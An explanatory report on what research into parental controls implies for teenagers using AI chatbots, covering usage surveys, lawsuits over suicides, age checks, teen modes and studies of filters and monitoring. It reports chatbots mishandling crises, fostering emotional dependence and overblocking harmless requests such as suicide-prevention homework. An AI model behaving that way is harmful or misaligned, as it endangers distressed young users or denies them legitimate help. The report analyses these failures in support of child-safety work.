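# What research on parental controls implies for protecting teenagers who use AI chatbots

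## Teenagers, AI chatbots and the kinds of protection on offer

AI chatbots are programs that answer typed or spoken messages on almost any subject. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Most American teenagers now use one. Since 2025, OpenAI and some of its competitors have added protections for users under 18. Many of these are parental controls, which are settings that let a parent limit, schedule or watch a child's use of a device or service. Phones, games consoles and social media have had such settings for years, and research on them is the best available guide to what the chatbot versions are likely to achieve. It is imperfect because a chatbot works differently from a website or a feed of other people's posts.

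### How many teenagers use chatbots, and for what

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents in autumn 2025. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, reported that 64% of the teenagers used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. The most common uses were looking things up (57%) and schoolwork (54%), and 47% had used a chatbot for fun. Far fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). In the same team's *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (2026), only 51% of the parents said that their teenager used chatbots.

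Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families and campaigns on children's safety online, also included younger children in its survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). It surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 67% had used a chatbot: 58% of those aged 9 to 12, 71% of those aged 13 to 15, and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. Asked which AI they used most often, 40% named ChatGPT and 24% a Google product.

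Pew's figure for getting emotional support from AI is 12%, while Common Sense Media found that 37% of children who use AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. The gap is partly because the 37% excludes the 14% of children who never use AI. Among all children surveyed, the figure is about 32%. The rest of the gap probably reflects wording, since discussing a problem is broader than getting emotional support, and perhaps the months between the surveys. So somewhere between one in eight and one in three young Americans have turned to an AI with personal problems.

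The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, got much higher figures from more than 5,500 school students. Ninety per cent had used a chatbot, and nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and as a companion or when stressed, lonely or anxious, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). But the students came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the charity, according to the Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They are therefore not a cross-section of the country, and the Pew and Common Sense figures are safer to rely on.

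### What the protections aim to prevent

Company rules, lawsuits and surveys keep returning to the same harms: mishandled crises, sexual or romantic role-play, emotional dependence, dangerous advice and skipped learning.

A chatbot mishandles a crisis when it gives a user in danger encouragement, or just more conversation, instead of a crisis referral, meaning a reply that points the user to a hotline, a professional or other help. Two deaths made this the most prominent of the harms. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after long use of Character.AI, a service where people talk with AI "characters" built mostly by other users. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in 2024, alleging that his extensive and intimate exchanges with the chatbots caused his death. The parties have since settled (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once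 Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Adam Raine, who was 16, also died by suicide, and his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was responsible. A jury is to hear that case, according to a July report (Digitalic, *Sycophancy*, 2026). OpenAI has disputed families' allegations over suicides (ABC7 San Francisco, *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety*, 2026). More suits have followed, including eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in a single October week (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

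The surveys can't show how chatbots affect teenagers in distress. In the Jed Foundation's data, students who turned to AI when upset were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the chatbots might be making things worse, or that students who were already struggling might be more likely to use them.

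Figures on sexual or romantic role-play are vaguer. In an earlier Common Sense Media survey, summarised by the children's mental health organisation CHC, about one in three teenagers had used AI companions (chatbots that play a friend, partner or character) for social purposes. Those purposes ranged from romance to conversation practice, so the figure doesn't show how many teenagers used companions for romance. In the March 2026 survey, 17% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 had seen something from a chatbot that they felt "wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age". Only a third of that group had told a trusted adult.

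As for emotional dependence, a fifth of the children who use AI told Common Sense Media that a month without it would be hard, as did 42% of daily users. A quarter of those who had discussed their feelings with AI sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. Dangerous advice is also a risk, since 57% of young AI users had sought information about their health or body. Violence is another concern. In April 2026, families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI, alleging that the attacker had talked with ChatGPT at length about guns.

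Skipped learning is almost certainly the most common harm on the list, though the least dramatic. In Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), 70% of teenagers reported using AI for schoolwork, and nearly two-thirds of those did so in ways the researchers classed as offloading critical thinking.

### Five families of protection

Companies use five kinds of protection: self-declared age limits, age assurance, default protections in a teen mode, parental controls, and bans on minors. Most services combine several.

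Self-declared age limits are the oldest kind of protection. The popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but users type in their own age and nobody checks it. This costs a company almost nothing and stops nobody who is willing to enter a false age, which is the simplest form of circumvention, or getting round a safeguard. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a separate survey of 1,211 young people, in which 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. The institute is Common Sense Media's AI research and testing arm. It takes some of its money from companies whose products it assesses, and it says that it keeps editorial control. Not all of those children lied about their age, since some will have used a parent's account and ChatGPT also works without signing up.

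Age assurance means any method of finding out a user's age or whether it is above a limit. Its stronger forms do not simply accept the age a user states. Age verification checks a document or official record. Age estimation guesses age from a physical feature, usually the face. Age prediction uses software to guess age from how someone uses an account, and OpenAI adopted it for ChatGPT in January 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model considers the age of the account, hours of activity, usage patterns, conversation topics and the user's stated age. Every age assurance system sometimes treats a minor as an adult (a missed minor) or an adult as a minor (a misjudged adult). Adjusting a given system to catch more minors also makes it misjudge more adults. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepted more misjudged adults in order to miss fewer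 minors, promising to apply teen settings whenever it was unsure of a user's age.

After the age check, a teenager gets the teen mode, the set of restrictions that a chatbot applies to accounts it classifies as belonging to users aged 13 to 17. It consists largely of default protections, which are on from the start and need no action by parent or child. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026) describes the main current example. The product is a bundle of settings, instructions to the model, classifiers (programs that sort messages into types, such as talk of self-harm) and interface changes, rather than a separate app or model. A setting that the teenager cannot turn off limits sexual, violent and self-harm content. OpenAI's rules for the model also forbid it to use romantic language with under-18s, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Teenagers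 who have been active for 90 minutes within three hours see a suggestion to take a break, and reminders steer homework questions towards Study Mode, which offers hints and questions before answers.

When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a teenager's account received the extra content protections only after a parent had linked to it. Since the August 2026 launch, those protections have applied by default, and parental controls add to them. For families in which no adult ever opens the settings page, this change could matter more than any single feature, provided that the age check puts the teenager in the right mode and the restrictions work. The institute's testers found failures in both the age check and the restrictions.

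Parental controls on ChatGPT work through linked accounts. Either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation, and the other has to accept it. The parent can then set Quiet Hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off voice, memory or image generation, and keep the teenager's conversations out of model training. Either of them can schedule Study Hours, when Study Mode is on by default. The teenager can unlink at any time, and the parent is notified. OpenAI also sends linked parents alerts about conversations its systems flag as dangerous. Software detects possible signs of self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, and if they see acute distress, they contact the parent by email, text and phone notification. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was adding alerts about eating disorders. OpenAI limits what an alert reveals.

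For that alert to help, the parent must know that the feature exists, have an account, and get the teenager to accept the link and keep it. The software must then detect a problem, the reviewers must agree, and the parent must read the message and know what to do next. A protection that works only if parents act, and whose failure is treated as theirs, shifts responsibility onto them. OpenAI itself advises parents not to rely on the settings and to talk with their teenagers too.

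Researchers use the term parental mediation for everything parents do to shape a child's use of media, with or without technical tools. Active mediation is talking with a child about what they do online and why some of it is risky. Restrictive mediation is setting rules and limits on time, content or services. Monitoring is checking what a child has done, openly or in secret. Quiet Hours are restrictive mediation carried out by software. An alert is a narrow kind of monitoring in which the company does the watching and tells the parent only about the most serious cases.

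Exclusion removes minors from a service or from its riskiest part. In autumn 2025, Character.AI announced an end to open-ended chats for under-18s. *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for a legislative hearing, pointed out that the change came only after Setzer's death and several lawsuits. A company can shut out only the minors it recognises, so exclusion depends entirely on age assurance, even though it looks like the firmest of the five protections. It also makes displacement more likely, meaning that teenagers move to another, often less protected service when one is restricted.

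Character.AI may close before the effects of its ban are clear. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put itself up for sale. It said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform was still running but would close if no bidder would keep it going. The court scheduled an auction for 1 December and a sale hearing for 3 and 4 December, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney's $20 million opening offer is for a licence to the intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

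Meta is relevant here mostly because of Instagram, which has restricted teen accounts and supervision tools for parents. Much of the older evidence on whether such tools work comes from Instagram. Account-based protection has a limit in the case of Google, because a teen mode inside a chatbot doesn't affect the AI summaries in search results. Three-quarters of 9- to 17-year-olds have used such summaries, more than have used chatbots.

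### Why a chatbot is harder to filter than a website

A conventional web filter works because the material exists before a child tries to view it. Someone can look at a pornography site, put its address on a list, and block it for every child on every visit. Device controls do the same with whole apps, by age rating or by requiring a parent's approval. A chatbot, by contrast, generates each reply when the user asks for it, and the same question can get a careful answer one day and a careless one the next. So the safeguard has to be part of the product, and only the company can add it, through the model's training and instructions and through classifiers that scan messages.

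The risk also builds over a conversation. A question about calories might be biology homework or part of an eating disorder, and often the only way to tell is to read the previous fifty messages, but a keyword filter checks one line at a time. Emotional dependence is even harder to catch, because it may develop over hours of pleasant talk with no forbidden content.

Blocking the whole service would solve both problems, but a parent who blocks ChatGPT to keep a teenager from using it for emotional support also blocks its more common use for schoolwork. More than half of American teenagers have used chatbots for schoolwork, and about one in eight for emotional support. Stricter settings inside the product have a milder version of this drawback, called overblocking, in which the chatbot refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, it might refuse to help a teenager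 research suicide prevention for a health class.

### What kinds of evidence exist

ChatGPT's parental controls are just over a year old, and its teen mode is less than four months old. Most of the evidence therefore comes from research on social media, pornography sites and device controls. The studies are of several kinds and suit different questions.

Surveys that compare families' rules with how their children fare cover large and varied groups, but they share a weakness with the Jed Foundation's data, since worried parents may set more rules because a child is already in difficulty. Trials that assign parental controls to some families and not others can separate cause from effect, and before-and-after comparisons can partly do so. Both kinds of study are scarce, and the California paper cites a literature review that found only one study comparing children's online experiences before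 and after their parents began using controls.

Company usage records show what share of eligible families turn a parental control on and keep it on. They are more reliable about this than parents' recollections, but they don't measure whether children are safer. Accuracy tests of age checks count the minors who pass as adults and the adults mistaken for minors, usually among volunteers who have no reason to cheat. Where age limits apply by law to a whole country or state, researchers can also study whether teenagers who want access get around the limits or move to other services.

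The only direct evidence on chatbots comes from testers who open accounts as teenagers and record the replies. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts this way on ChatGPT, before and after the August launch. Testers can check whether a crisis referral appears when it should, or whether a parent's phone receives the alert. Because they are adults working from a script, their results don't show how a real teenager would have taken the reply.

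## Surveys that compare parents' rules with what happens to teenagers

Most research on parental mediation relies on questionnaires. Researchers typically recruit several hundred teenagers and ask whether their parents set time limits, look through their phones or talk with them about the internet. They also ask how long the teenagers spend online and what problems they have had there, such as bullying or approaches from strangers. Then they look for associations between the answers, such as teenagers with strict parents reporting fewer hours online.

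Nearly all of these studies are cross-sectional, meaning researchers question each family once. In the few longitudinal studies, researchers return to the same families months or years later, which gives them some chance of seeing whether the rule or the problem came first.

### Talking, setting rules and checking

The fullest recent survey of this work is *Parental mediation and the use of social networks* (Sevilla-Fernández, Díaz-López and colleagues, 2025). It covers 32 studies, selected from 581 publications, with about 32,000 participants aged 9 to 18. All but three of the studies were cross-sectional. The reviewers concluded that mediation reduces both time on social networks and the risks of using them, and that restriction does so more reliably than other approaches.

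Their own tables give weaker support than that. The tables count how many studies found a link in each direction but give no effect sizes, so a strong association counts the same as a barely detectable one. They also divide everything parents do into "restrictive" and "enabling" mediation, and "enabling" covers talking with a child as well as monitoring and technical controls. Regrouping the studies by what parents did gives a clearer picture. Some studies appear in more than one row.

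| What parents did | Time on social networks | Bullying or contact with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Talked or gave guidance (active mediation) | Less in 1 study, no link in 2, more in 4 | Lower in all 5 studies |
| Set rules and limits (restrictive mediation) | Less in 7 studies, no link in 4, more in 3 | Lower in 3 studies, no link in 2, higher in 2, different by age in 1 |
| Checked or supervised (monitoring) | Less in 2 studies, no link in 4, more in 2 | Lower in both studies |

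Talking with teenagers about the internet has the most consistent record against bullying and contact with strangers. In all five studies, from Belgium, China, Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, teenagers whose parents talked with them about it reported less bullying or less contact with strangers. Talking doesn't seem to reduce the time teenagers spend online, and in four studies those whose parents talked with them more also used social networks more. The results on privacy conflict. Malaysian and Chinese teenagers whose parents talked with them more also gave away more personal information, while a Singaporean study found the reverse.

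The evidence for restriction is strongest on screen time, although half of the 14 studies found no link or linked restriction to more screen time. The evidence is also fairly good on privacy. In an American survey of 462 teenagers, those whose parents used controls were less likely to have a public profile, share passwords or lie about their age. Results on bullying and contact with strangers are mixed. Malaysian teenagers with stricter parents had more contact with strangers, and a longitudinal American study linked restriction to more bullying. Sevilla-Fernández and colleagues suggest a "boomerang" effect, in which forbidding something makes it more attractive.

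The effects of parents' rules may also depend on age. One American study linked limits on social media to less fear of missing out among children but more among adolescents. A rule that suits a 10-year-old may therefore work badly for 13- to 17-year-olds, the group a chatbot's teen mode is meant for.

Monitoring has no consistent link with time online. Two studies linked it to less bullying, but both were large Spanish surveys that measured "parental supervision", a broad term that can include a lot of ordinary parental attention. Two small studies examined technical controls separately, and both linked them to less use of social networks.

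Earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies into one estimate, disagree about which approach works best. One cited by Sevilla-Fernández and colleagues found that restriction was associated with less use of digital media, while talking made no difference. Other reviews found talking more successful against cyberbullying. *Preteens social media use*, a 2025 study of parents and their children, cites a meta-analysis by Chen and Shi as evidence that mediation, especially restriction, reduces harm from digital media. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of outcome, since restriction looks better in studies of hours of use and talking in studies of bullying.

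Two other weaknesses in these studies matter for chatbots. Only six of the 32 questioned parents as well as teenagers, so most rely on the teenager's account of both the parenting and the problem. None examined whether mediation affects the benefits of social networks for young people. A rule that reduced problems would therefore have looked like a success even if it also halved a teenager's useful contact with friends or help with homework.

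### Parental control software

Parental controls are only one part of parental mediation, and few studies isolate them. Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone (2023), in *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?*, looked for those that do. In March 2021 they searched five databases for research published since 2010 and found 1,160 articles after removing duplicates. Forty were relevant and rigorous enough to analyse. Fourteen of these covered which families use controls and why, and 30 reported outcomes, with four doing both.

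Of the 30 studies with outcomes:

- 17 reported a benefit, usually less exposure to some online risk;
- 12 found no change, in some cases because children got round the controls easily;
- 6 found that controls cost children something useful, such as information, digital skills or time with friends;
- 8 reported harm, mostly family conflict, distrust or a loss of privacy.

The figures add up to more than 30 because some studies reported several kinds of outcome.

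The tally of 17 to 12 in favor of parental controls overstates the evidence for them. Twenty of the 30 studies were surveys, which can't establish cause, and most of the others relied on interviews or on comments and app reviews. Stoilova and colleagues weighted qualitative and quantitative studies equally, so one of the 17 benefits comes from interviews about ten children aged 2 to 6. Another comes from a European survey in which filters explained less than 0.5% of the differences in children's exposure to sexual content.

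Among the studies that found benefits, the effects were generally small. A Spanish survey found that controls made a very small difference to cyberbullying and that ordinary parental supervision was more effective. Pupils at an Australian school viewed much less pornography after the school adopted a control app, but it had also introduced media literacy lessons and tougher punishments. In an American study of girls who had been maltreated, parents' efforts to teach and enforce online safety reduced exposure to sexual content and solicitation, while control software alone did not.

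The drawbacks of parental controls also vary between surveys. A Russian survey linked controls to weaker digital skills and less knowledge of internet safety, whereas an American one found no sign that they limited what children did online. Teenagers aged 14 to 18 and their parents described harms that included software blocking innocent material.

Stoilova and colleagues concluded that parental controls have little support as a stand-alone measure. The controls can help as part of a wider approach in which parents and children talk and agree on the rules together, although the researchers say even this needs more study. The only before-and-after study they found showed no effect.

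### Home internet filters

Researchers have tested pornography filters more carefully than any other parental control. These filters also have the simplest task, since they either block the material or don't. Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute ran two studies of them.

*Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (Przybylski and Nash, 2017) is based on interviews in British homes with 515 adolescents aged 12 to 15 and a parent or carer of each. The interviewers asked the parents whether they used the filters that broadband companies provide for the whole household. Of the parents, 115 did, 277 did not, and 123 did not know. The interviewers asked the adolescents about seven kinds of bad experience in the past year, including seeing upsetting sexual material and feeling pressure to share photos or personal information.

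The researchers expected fewer bad experiences in filtered homes but did not find them. They used a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Depending on the experience, the results were between 1.4 and 12 times more likely if filters did nothing than if they worked as predicted. Adolescents in filtered homes were slightly more likely to report pressure to share. About one in ten said they knew how to disable a filter, but that made no difference either.

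Zawya (2017) reported that 17% of adolescents with filters had bad experiences, compared with 22% of those without. The researchers attributed the gap to chance, but the sample included only 115 homes with filters, so the study could have missed a real difference of that size.

The larger of the two datasets in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (Przybylski and Nash, 2018) covered 13,176 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 16, nearly all from European Union countries. Interviewers visited them in 2010. The children wrote their answers about sexual material on paper and sealed them in an envelope, which made it easier to answer honestly.

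About 23% of children in unfiltered homes had seen some form of online sexual material in the past year, compared with about 16% in filtered homes. The researchers adapted a measure from medicine, the number of patients doctors must treat for one to benefit, to calculate how many households must filter to spare one child an exposure over the year. The number was 15 for any sexual material, and for specific types it ranged from 17 for nudity to 77 for violent sex. The researchers had decided that a useful filter should need fewer than ten households.

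Ten households is a strict threshold for something as cheap as a filter, and many parents would accept 15. But the true number is probably higher, because age explains some of the gap. Parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to use filters as parents of 16-year-olds, and 16-year-olds were nearly five times as likely to have seen sexual material. Homes with filters therefore tended to have younger children, who see less of it anyway. If the sample had equal numbers at each age, this would account for about three of the seven percentage points, and the remaining gap would put the number of households nearer 30.

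Przybylski and Nash used the second dataset to test directly whether filters protect teenagers. They preregistered the study, publishing their analysis plan before collecting the data so that they could not choose afterwards which comparisons to report. They surveyed 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 and 15 and a parent or carer of each. Nearly half of the homes used filters, and the sample was large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the effect they were looking for. They found no protective effect. About 39% of the adolescents had seen sexual material in the past six months, whether or not their home had a filter. Exposure to violent pornography was higher in filtered homes, at 14% against 7%.

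Filters are unlikely to have doubled exposure to violent pornography. Some parents probably switched the filter on after finding out what their child had been watching. This could also hide a real benefit, so a single round of questionnaires cannot show that filters are "entirely ineffective", as the researchers concluded. They did call for randomised trials. These results make a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

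### How parents come to know things

In 2000 Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr, psychologists working in Sweden, challenged how their field thought about monitoring. Earlier studies had found that children got into less trouble when their parents knew where they were, whom they were with and what they were doing. Researchers had called this knowledge "monitoring" and concluded that parents should keep a closer watch. To find out how parents got the knowledge, Stattin and Kerr surveyed 703 fourteen-year-olds and their parents, and separated three sources: the child volunteering information, the parents asking for it, and the parents controlling where the child could go. Most of the knowledge came from what children chose to tell, and this openness was more closely linked to good behaviour than parents' questions or control were.

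In 2004 Anne Fletcher, Laurence Steinberg and Meeshay Williams-Wheeler challenged this finding, reporting that parental control was associated with greater parental knowledge and less delinquency among American adolescents, even after accounting for warmth. Kerr, Stattin and William Burk replied in 2010 with data collected over two years from 938 Swedish pupils and their parents. What the pupils volunteered predicted how much their parents later knew and how the pupils' behaviour changed, while parents' questions and rules predicted neither.

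Researchers disagree about whether watching teenagers adds anything, but neither side denies that parents rely heavily on what their children tell them. Children's willingness to talk depends partly on how their parents have reacted before, so a parent who responds to every admission with a new ban will probably be told less.

### Why an association is not an effect

Rachel Lanier, a lawyer for the young woman known as KGM who sued Meta and Google over social media addiction, described Meta's internal research to the United States Senate. According to *Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (2026), Meta surveyed about 1,000 American teenagers and linked their answers to records of what they did on Instagram. Whether parents followed, monitored or set rules for their teenagers was not associated with how attentive or self-controlled the teenagers felt. Teenagers whose parents monitored their accounts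 spent more time on the platform and scored higher on a measure of potentially problematic use.

Lanier concluded that Instagram's design "overwhelms" parents' efforts. The data could equally reflect reverse causation, with parents responding to a problem they had noticed. They also provide little evidence about Instagram's own supervision settings, because the questions Lanier describes were about following, monitoring and rules in general. Meta marked the March 2024 report as work in progress. In *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), published months before Lanier's testimony, Meta accused plaintiffs' lawyers of citing its internal documents selectively. Still, usage records are better evidence than a teenager's guess at hours spent, and the finding is plausible because ordinary parental behaviour would produce it.

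A made-up example shows how badly reverse causation can mislead. Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers have begun to use an app compulsively. The parents of 120 of them notice and start monitoring. Among the other 800 families, 160 monitor out of general caution. Now suppose monitoring ends the problem for a quarter of the 120 teenagers, leaving 90. A researcher who then surveys all 1,000 families finds the problem in 90 of the 280 monitored teenagers, or 32%, and in 80 of the 720 others, or 11%. Monitored teenagers are about three times as likely to have the problem, even though monitoring helped 30 of them and harmed none.

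Longitudinal studies reduce this difficulty but don't remove it. One of the three longitudinal studies in the review by Sevilla-Fernández and colleagues followed 352 Dutch adolescents. Rules that the researchers called reactive went with more compulsive use of social media, while restrictive rules went with less. Better conversation between parent and child also went with less compulsive use, but how often they talked made no difference. In a Latvian study that Stoilova and colleagues included, parental controls predicted compulsive internet use a year later. The researchers blamed overly strict parenting, but parents may see the early signs well before a questionnaire picks them up, and install the controls for that reason.

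Other errors make restriction look better than it is. Teenagers who expect to lose their phone if they admit to something have a reason to keep quiet, even in a survey. Przybylski and Nash worried that adolescents in their 2017 interviews might not admit bad experiences to an adult. If teenagers in stricter homes keep quiet more often, they will underreport their problems more than other teenagers do. Strict parents may also differ from other parents in ways that questionnaires don't fully capture. The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, found that the link between heavy social media use and poor mental health disappeared when it compared teenagers with similar personalities and relationships with their parents. Much of the apparent effect of a rule may likewise come from the kind of family that makes it.

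Parents and teenagers also disagree about what happens at home. Symons, Ponnet and colleagues (2017), in *A Factorial Validation of Parental Mediation Strategies with Regard to Internet Use*, questioned the mother, the father and a teenager in each of 357 families. All three recognised the same six kinds of mediation but reported different amounts of it, so a study's results can depend on whom it asks. Parents and teenagers also differed in Pew's survey, where fewer parents than teenagers reported that the teenager used chatbots.

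### What carries over to chatbots

The case for talking with teenagers carries over best to chatbots, because talking doesn't depend on a particular technology. A parent can explain that a chatbot has no feelings and sometimes gives bad advice, much as parents explain that a stranger online may be lying. But the evidence for talking is strongest on bullying and strangers, which a chatbot conversation doesn't involve. The nearest equivalent to emotional dependence in this research is compulsive use of social media, and the results there are mixed. A Chinese survey found less addiction among adolescents whose parents talked with them, a Saudi survey found no link, and a large Russian survey found more addiction where parents gave more support. The Dutch result on the quality of conversation is probably the most useful of these, because that study followed families over time.

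Stattin and Kerr's point about disclosure may apply even more strongly to chatbots than to the offline activities of Swedish 14-year-olds. Friends and neighbours might see a teenager in bad company, and a parent can follow a public Instagram account, but nobody else is present in a conversation with ChatGPT. Unless the teenager mentions it, the parent learns only what the company chooses to pass on. Common Sense Media's survey suggests that most young users stay silent even when something from a chatbot has felt wrong.

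The studies of monitoring are a poor guide to the new alerts, because monitoring in those studies mostly meant that a parent asked questions, followed an account or looked through a phone. A chatbot company's software can scan every message and alert the parent to the one that matters, even if the child would never have raised it. Companies also offer broader monitoring. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) describes a feature that shows parents the topics their teenager has raised with Meta AI, even when the chatbot declined to answer.

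A running list of the topics a teenager discusses with a chatbot may start a useful conversation. It may also persuade the teenager to take private questions to another service. Stoilova and colleagues found distrust in some families, so this risk is more than theoretical. An alert that a company sends only in an emergency intrudes much less than a list of topics, so the older evidence against surveillance applies less to it.

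If the findings on restriction hold, time limits such as Quiet Hours will probably reduce how much teenagers use chatbots. It is much less certain whether they would make teenagers safer, because one short conversation in a crisis can do more damage than hours of homework help, and the limits apply equally to both. The evidence that rules imposed by parents help also gets weaker as teenagers get older.

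The findings on blocking whole categories of content apply least to chatbots. A home filter works only on the home network, and Przybylski and Nash pointed out that adolescents can get online almost anywhere. A teen mode applies on any device where the teenager logs in to the account, so the failure of home filters doesn't show that a teen mode will fail. Success against pornography sites, which a filter can list in advance, also wouldn't show that a chatbot can recognise a dangerous conversation. Only direct tests of the chatbots can show how well they do that.

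Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, argue that researchers should fix the weaknesses of past work on young people and technology before there are many studies of AI. For parental controls, that would mean surveying parents and teenagers separately, repeating the surveys over time and checking the answers against usage records. Chatbot companies already hold these records, including the date each parent linked an account. With those dates, researchers could at least check whether a teenager's trouble began before or after the parent intervened.

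## Trials and before-and-after studies of parental controls

Random assignment avoids the reverse causation that weakens most surveys, because it puts roughly equal numbers of worried parents in each group. Few researchers have used it to study parental controls, and most experiments that sound relevant tested lessons for parents rather than software.

### Lessons for parents

The main summary of those experiments is *Effect of Digital Safety Interventions on Parental Practices* (Zgambo, 2025), a meta-analysis in *JMIR Pediatrics and Parenting* of 11 studies published between 2012 and 2024. Six were randomised trials. The other five were quasi-experiments, which compare groups, or one group before and after, without assigning families at random. All 11 involved teaching parents, in anything from a single session to a nine-week course. The studies were small, with 28 to 360 parent-child pairs,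 and none followed families for more than four months. The children ranged from toddlers to teenagers.

Most of the results concern what parents know, intend and do. Parents generally learned from the courses. In the largest trial, with 360 families, parents who took the course knew more about screen time three months later and spent less time on screens themselves. Changes in how parents treated their children were weaker. In one study, parents did more to limit their children's screen time two weeks after the course, but the difference from the control group was no longer significant at two months.

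Screen time was the only outcome for children that the reviewers could pool. In five randomised trials with 1,091 participants, it fell by 0.47 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.85), which the reviewers class as small because it is under 0.5. Results varied widely, with almost no change in one trial (0.05) and a very large fall in another (1.22), so the average is a poor guide to what any particular course would do.

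The three quasi-experiments add no usable evidence. Their pooled result has the opposite sign and an interval from −4.36 to 8.16, and one of them had only 12 participants. When the reviewers recalculated the average for all eight studies, leaving out one at a time, it was significant only without that 12-person study. They call this result robust, which is hard to accept.

They also rated most of the studies as having a low risk of bias, but only two of the six randomised trials clearly kept participants from knowing which group they were in. Parents who have just taken a course on screen time know which answers the researchers hope for, and this may bias what they report.

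Even a reliable fall in screen time would not show that children were safer. A study of cyberbullying among adolescents found no significant change in bullying others or being bullied, and none of the 11 studies measured grooming or exposure to harmful content. For chatbots, the meta-analysis supports the modest claim that teaching parents can change what they know and perhaps how long their children spend on screens.

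Two other trials are more relevant to emotional dependence because they measured compulsive use. Yap, Fokas and colleagues (2025) rate them as the strongest evidence on families in *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions*, a Cambridge review of 70 interventions. In the first (n = 157), parents learned to spot warning signs and to move between discussion, negotiation and temporary limits. Their children's problematic use fell compared with families on a waiting list. In the second (n = 92), parents and adolescents attended six sessions together, and better communication between them partly explained the fall in problematic internet use. Most trials of this kind recruit families who already have a problem or are looking for help, so the results may not hold for other families.

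### Software, curfews and time limits

Apple's Screen Time and Google's Family Link are probably the controls parents know best. Yap and colleagues list both among widely used tools that lack proper evaluation.

The closest thing to a proper trial of parental control software took place in Chile. Gallego, Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2020), in *Parental Monitoring and Children's Internet Use*, worked with 7,707 parents whose children, aged about 13, had received a free laptop and a year of free internet from the government. The families were poor and the children had good grades. For 14 weeks every parent got a weekly text message, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four versions:

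- a general reminder that the child should make good use of the laptop;
- the reminder plus the amount of data the child had used that week, compared with a typical child;
- the reminder plus an offer of help with installing the parental controls in Windows 8;
- all of these together.

The internet provider supplied daily records of use, so the main result didn't depend on anyone's memory. Drop-out also had little effect on that result, although the follow-up phone survey reached only 5,001 of the parents.

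In a trial by Gallego and colleagues, offering poor families help with parental controls had no significant effect on internet use. Only about 15% of the parents accepted the help, and use did not fall in the days after they installed the software. Even if the software had cut use by a fifth in those homes, the average across all the families offered help would have dropped by only 3%, which the trial could easily have missed. The trial therefore showed that offering controls to poor families achieves little, but it gave weaker evidence that the software itself has no effect.

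Telling parents how much their child was online worked better. It cut use by 6% to 10%, or roughly seven minutes a day out of three hours, and the effect lasted after the messages stopped. The drop was largest among children who used the internet heavily and whose parents had not thought it was too much. Some parents responded with punishment and others with calm discussion.

This is the most encouraging experimental result for chatbot alerts, which also tell parents something they may not know. It is limited, though, because the messages reported only how much data the children used, and the researchers couldn't see what they were doing online. A parent who learns that a child is suicidal also faces a much harder situation than one who learns that a child has downloaded a lot of video.

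Stricter limits have more visible effects, but few families agree to them. In a Danish randomised trial that Yap and colleagues describe, 89 families either carried on as usual or gave up their smartphones and tablets for two weeks and kept other leisure screen time to three hours a week. Children whose families gave up the devices had fewer behavioural difficulties at the end. However, only 92 of 1,420 families agreed to take part and completed the first assessments, and nobody knows whether the benefit lasted after the families got their devices back.

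Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), commissioned by the British government, describes interviews with 309 households, each with a child aged 13 to 17, before and after a month of restrictions in May. Depending on their group, parents used the phone's own settings to cap each social media app at 15 minutes a day, block the apps from 9pm to 7am, or remove them. A fourth group changed nothing. All but two households gave a second interview, but not all kept to the rules.

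| Restriction | Kept fully | Kept with small changes | Not kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes per app per day | 32 | 28 | 15 |
| No social media from 9pm to 7am | 53 | 23 | 5 |
| Apps removed | 51 | 19 | 3 |

Families liked the curfew best and reported better sleep, though many teenagers used the apps more before 9pm or early in the morning. Others switched to a laptop or an old phone, and some parents gave extra time when asked. Families that removed the apps reported the best concentration and the most isolation from friends.

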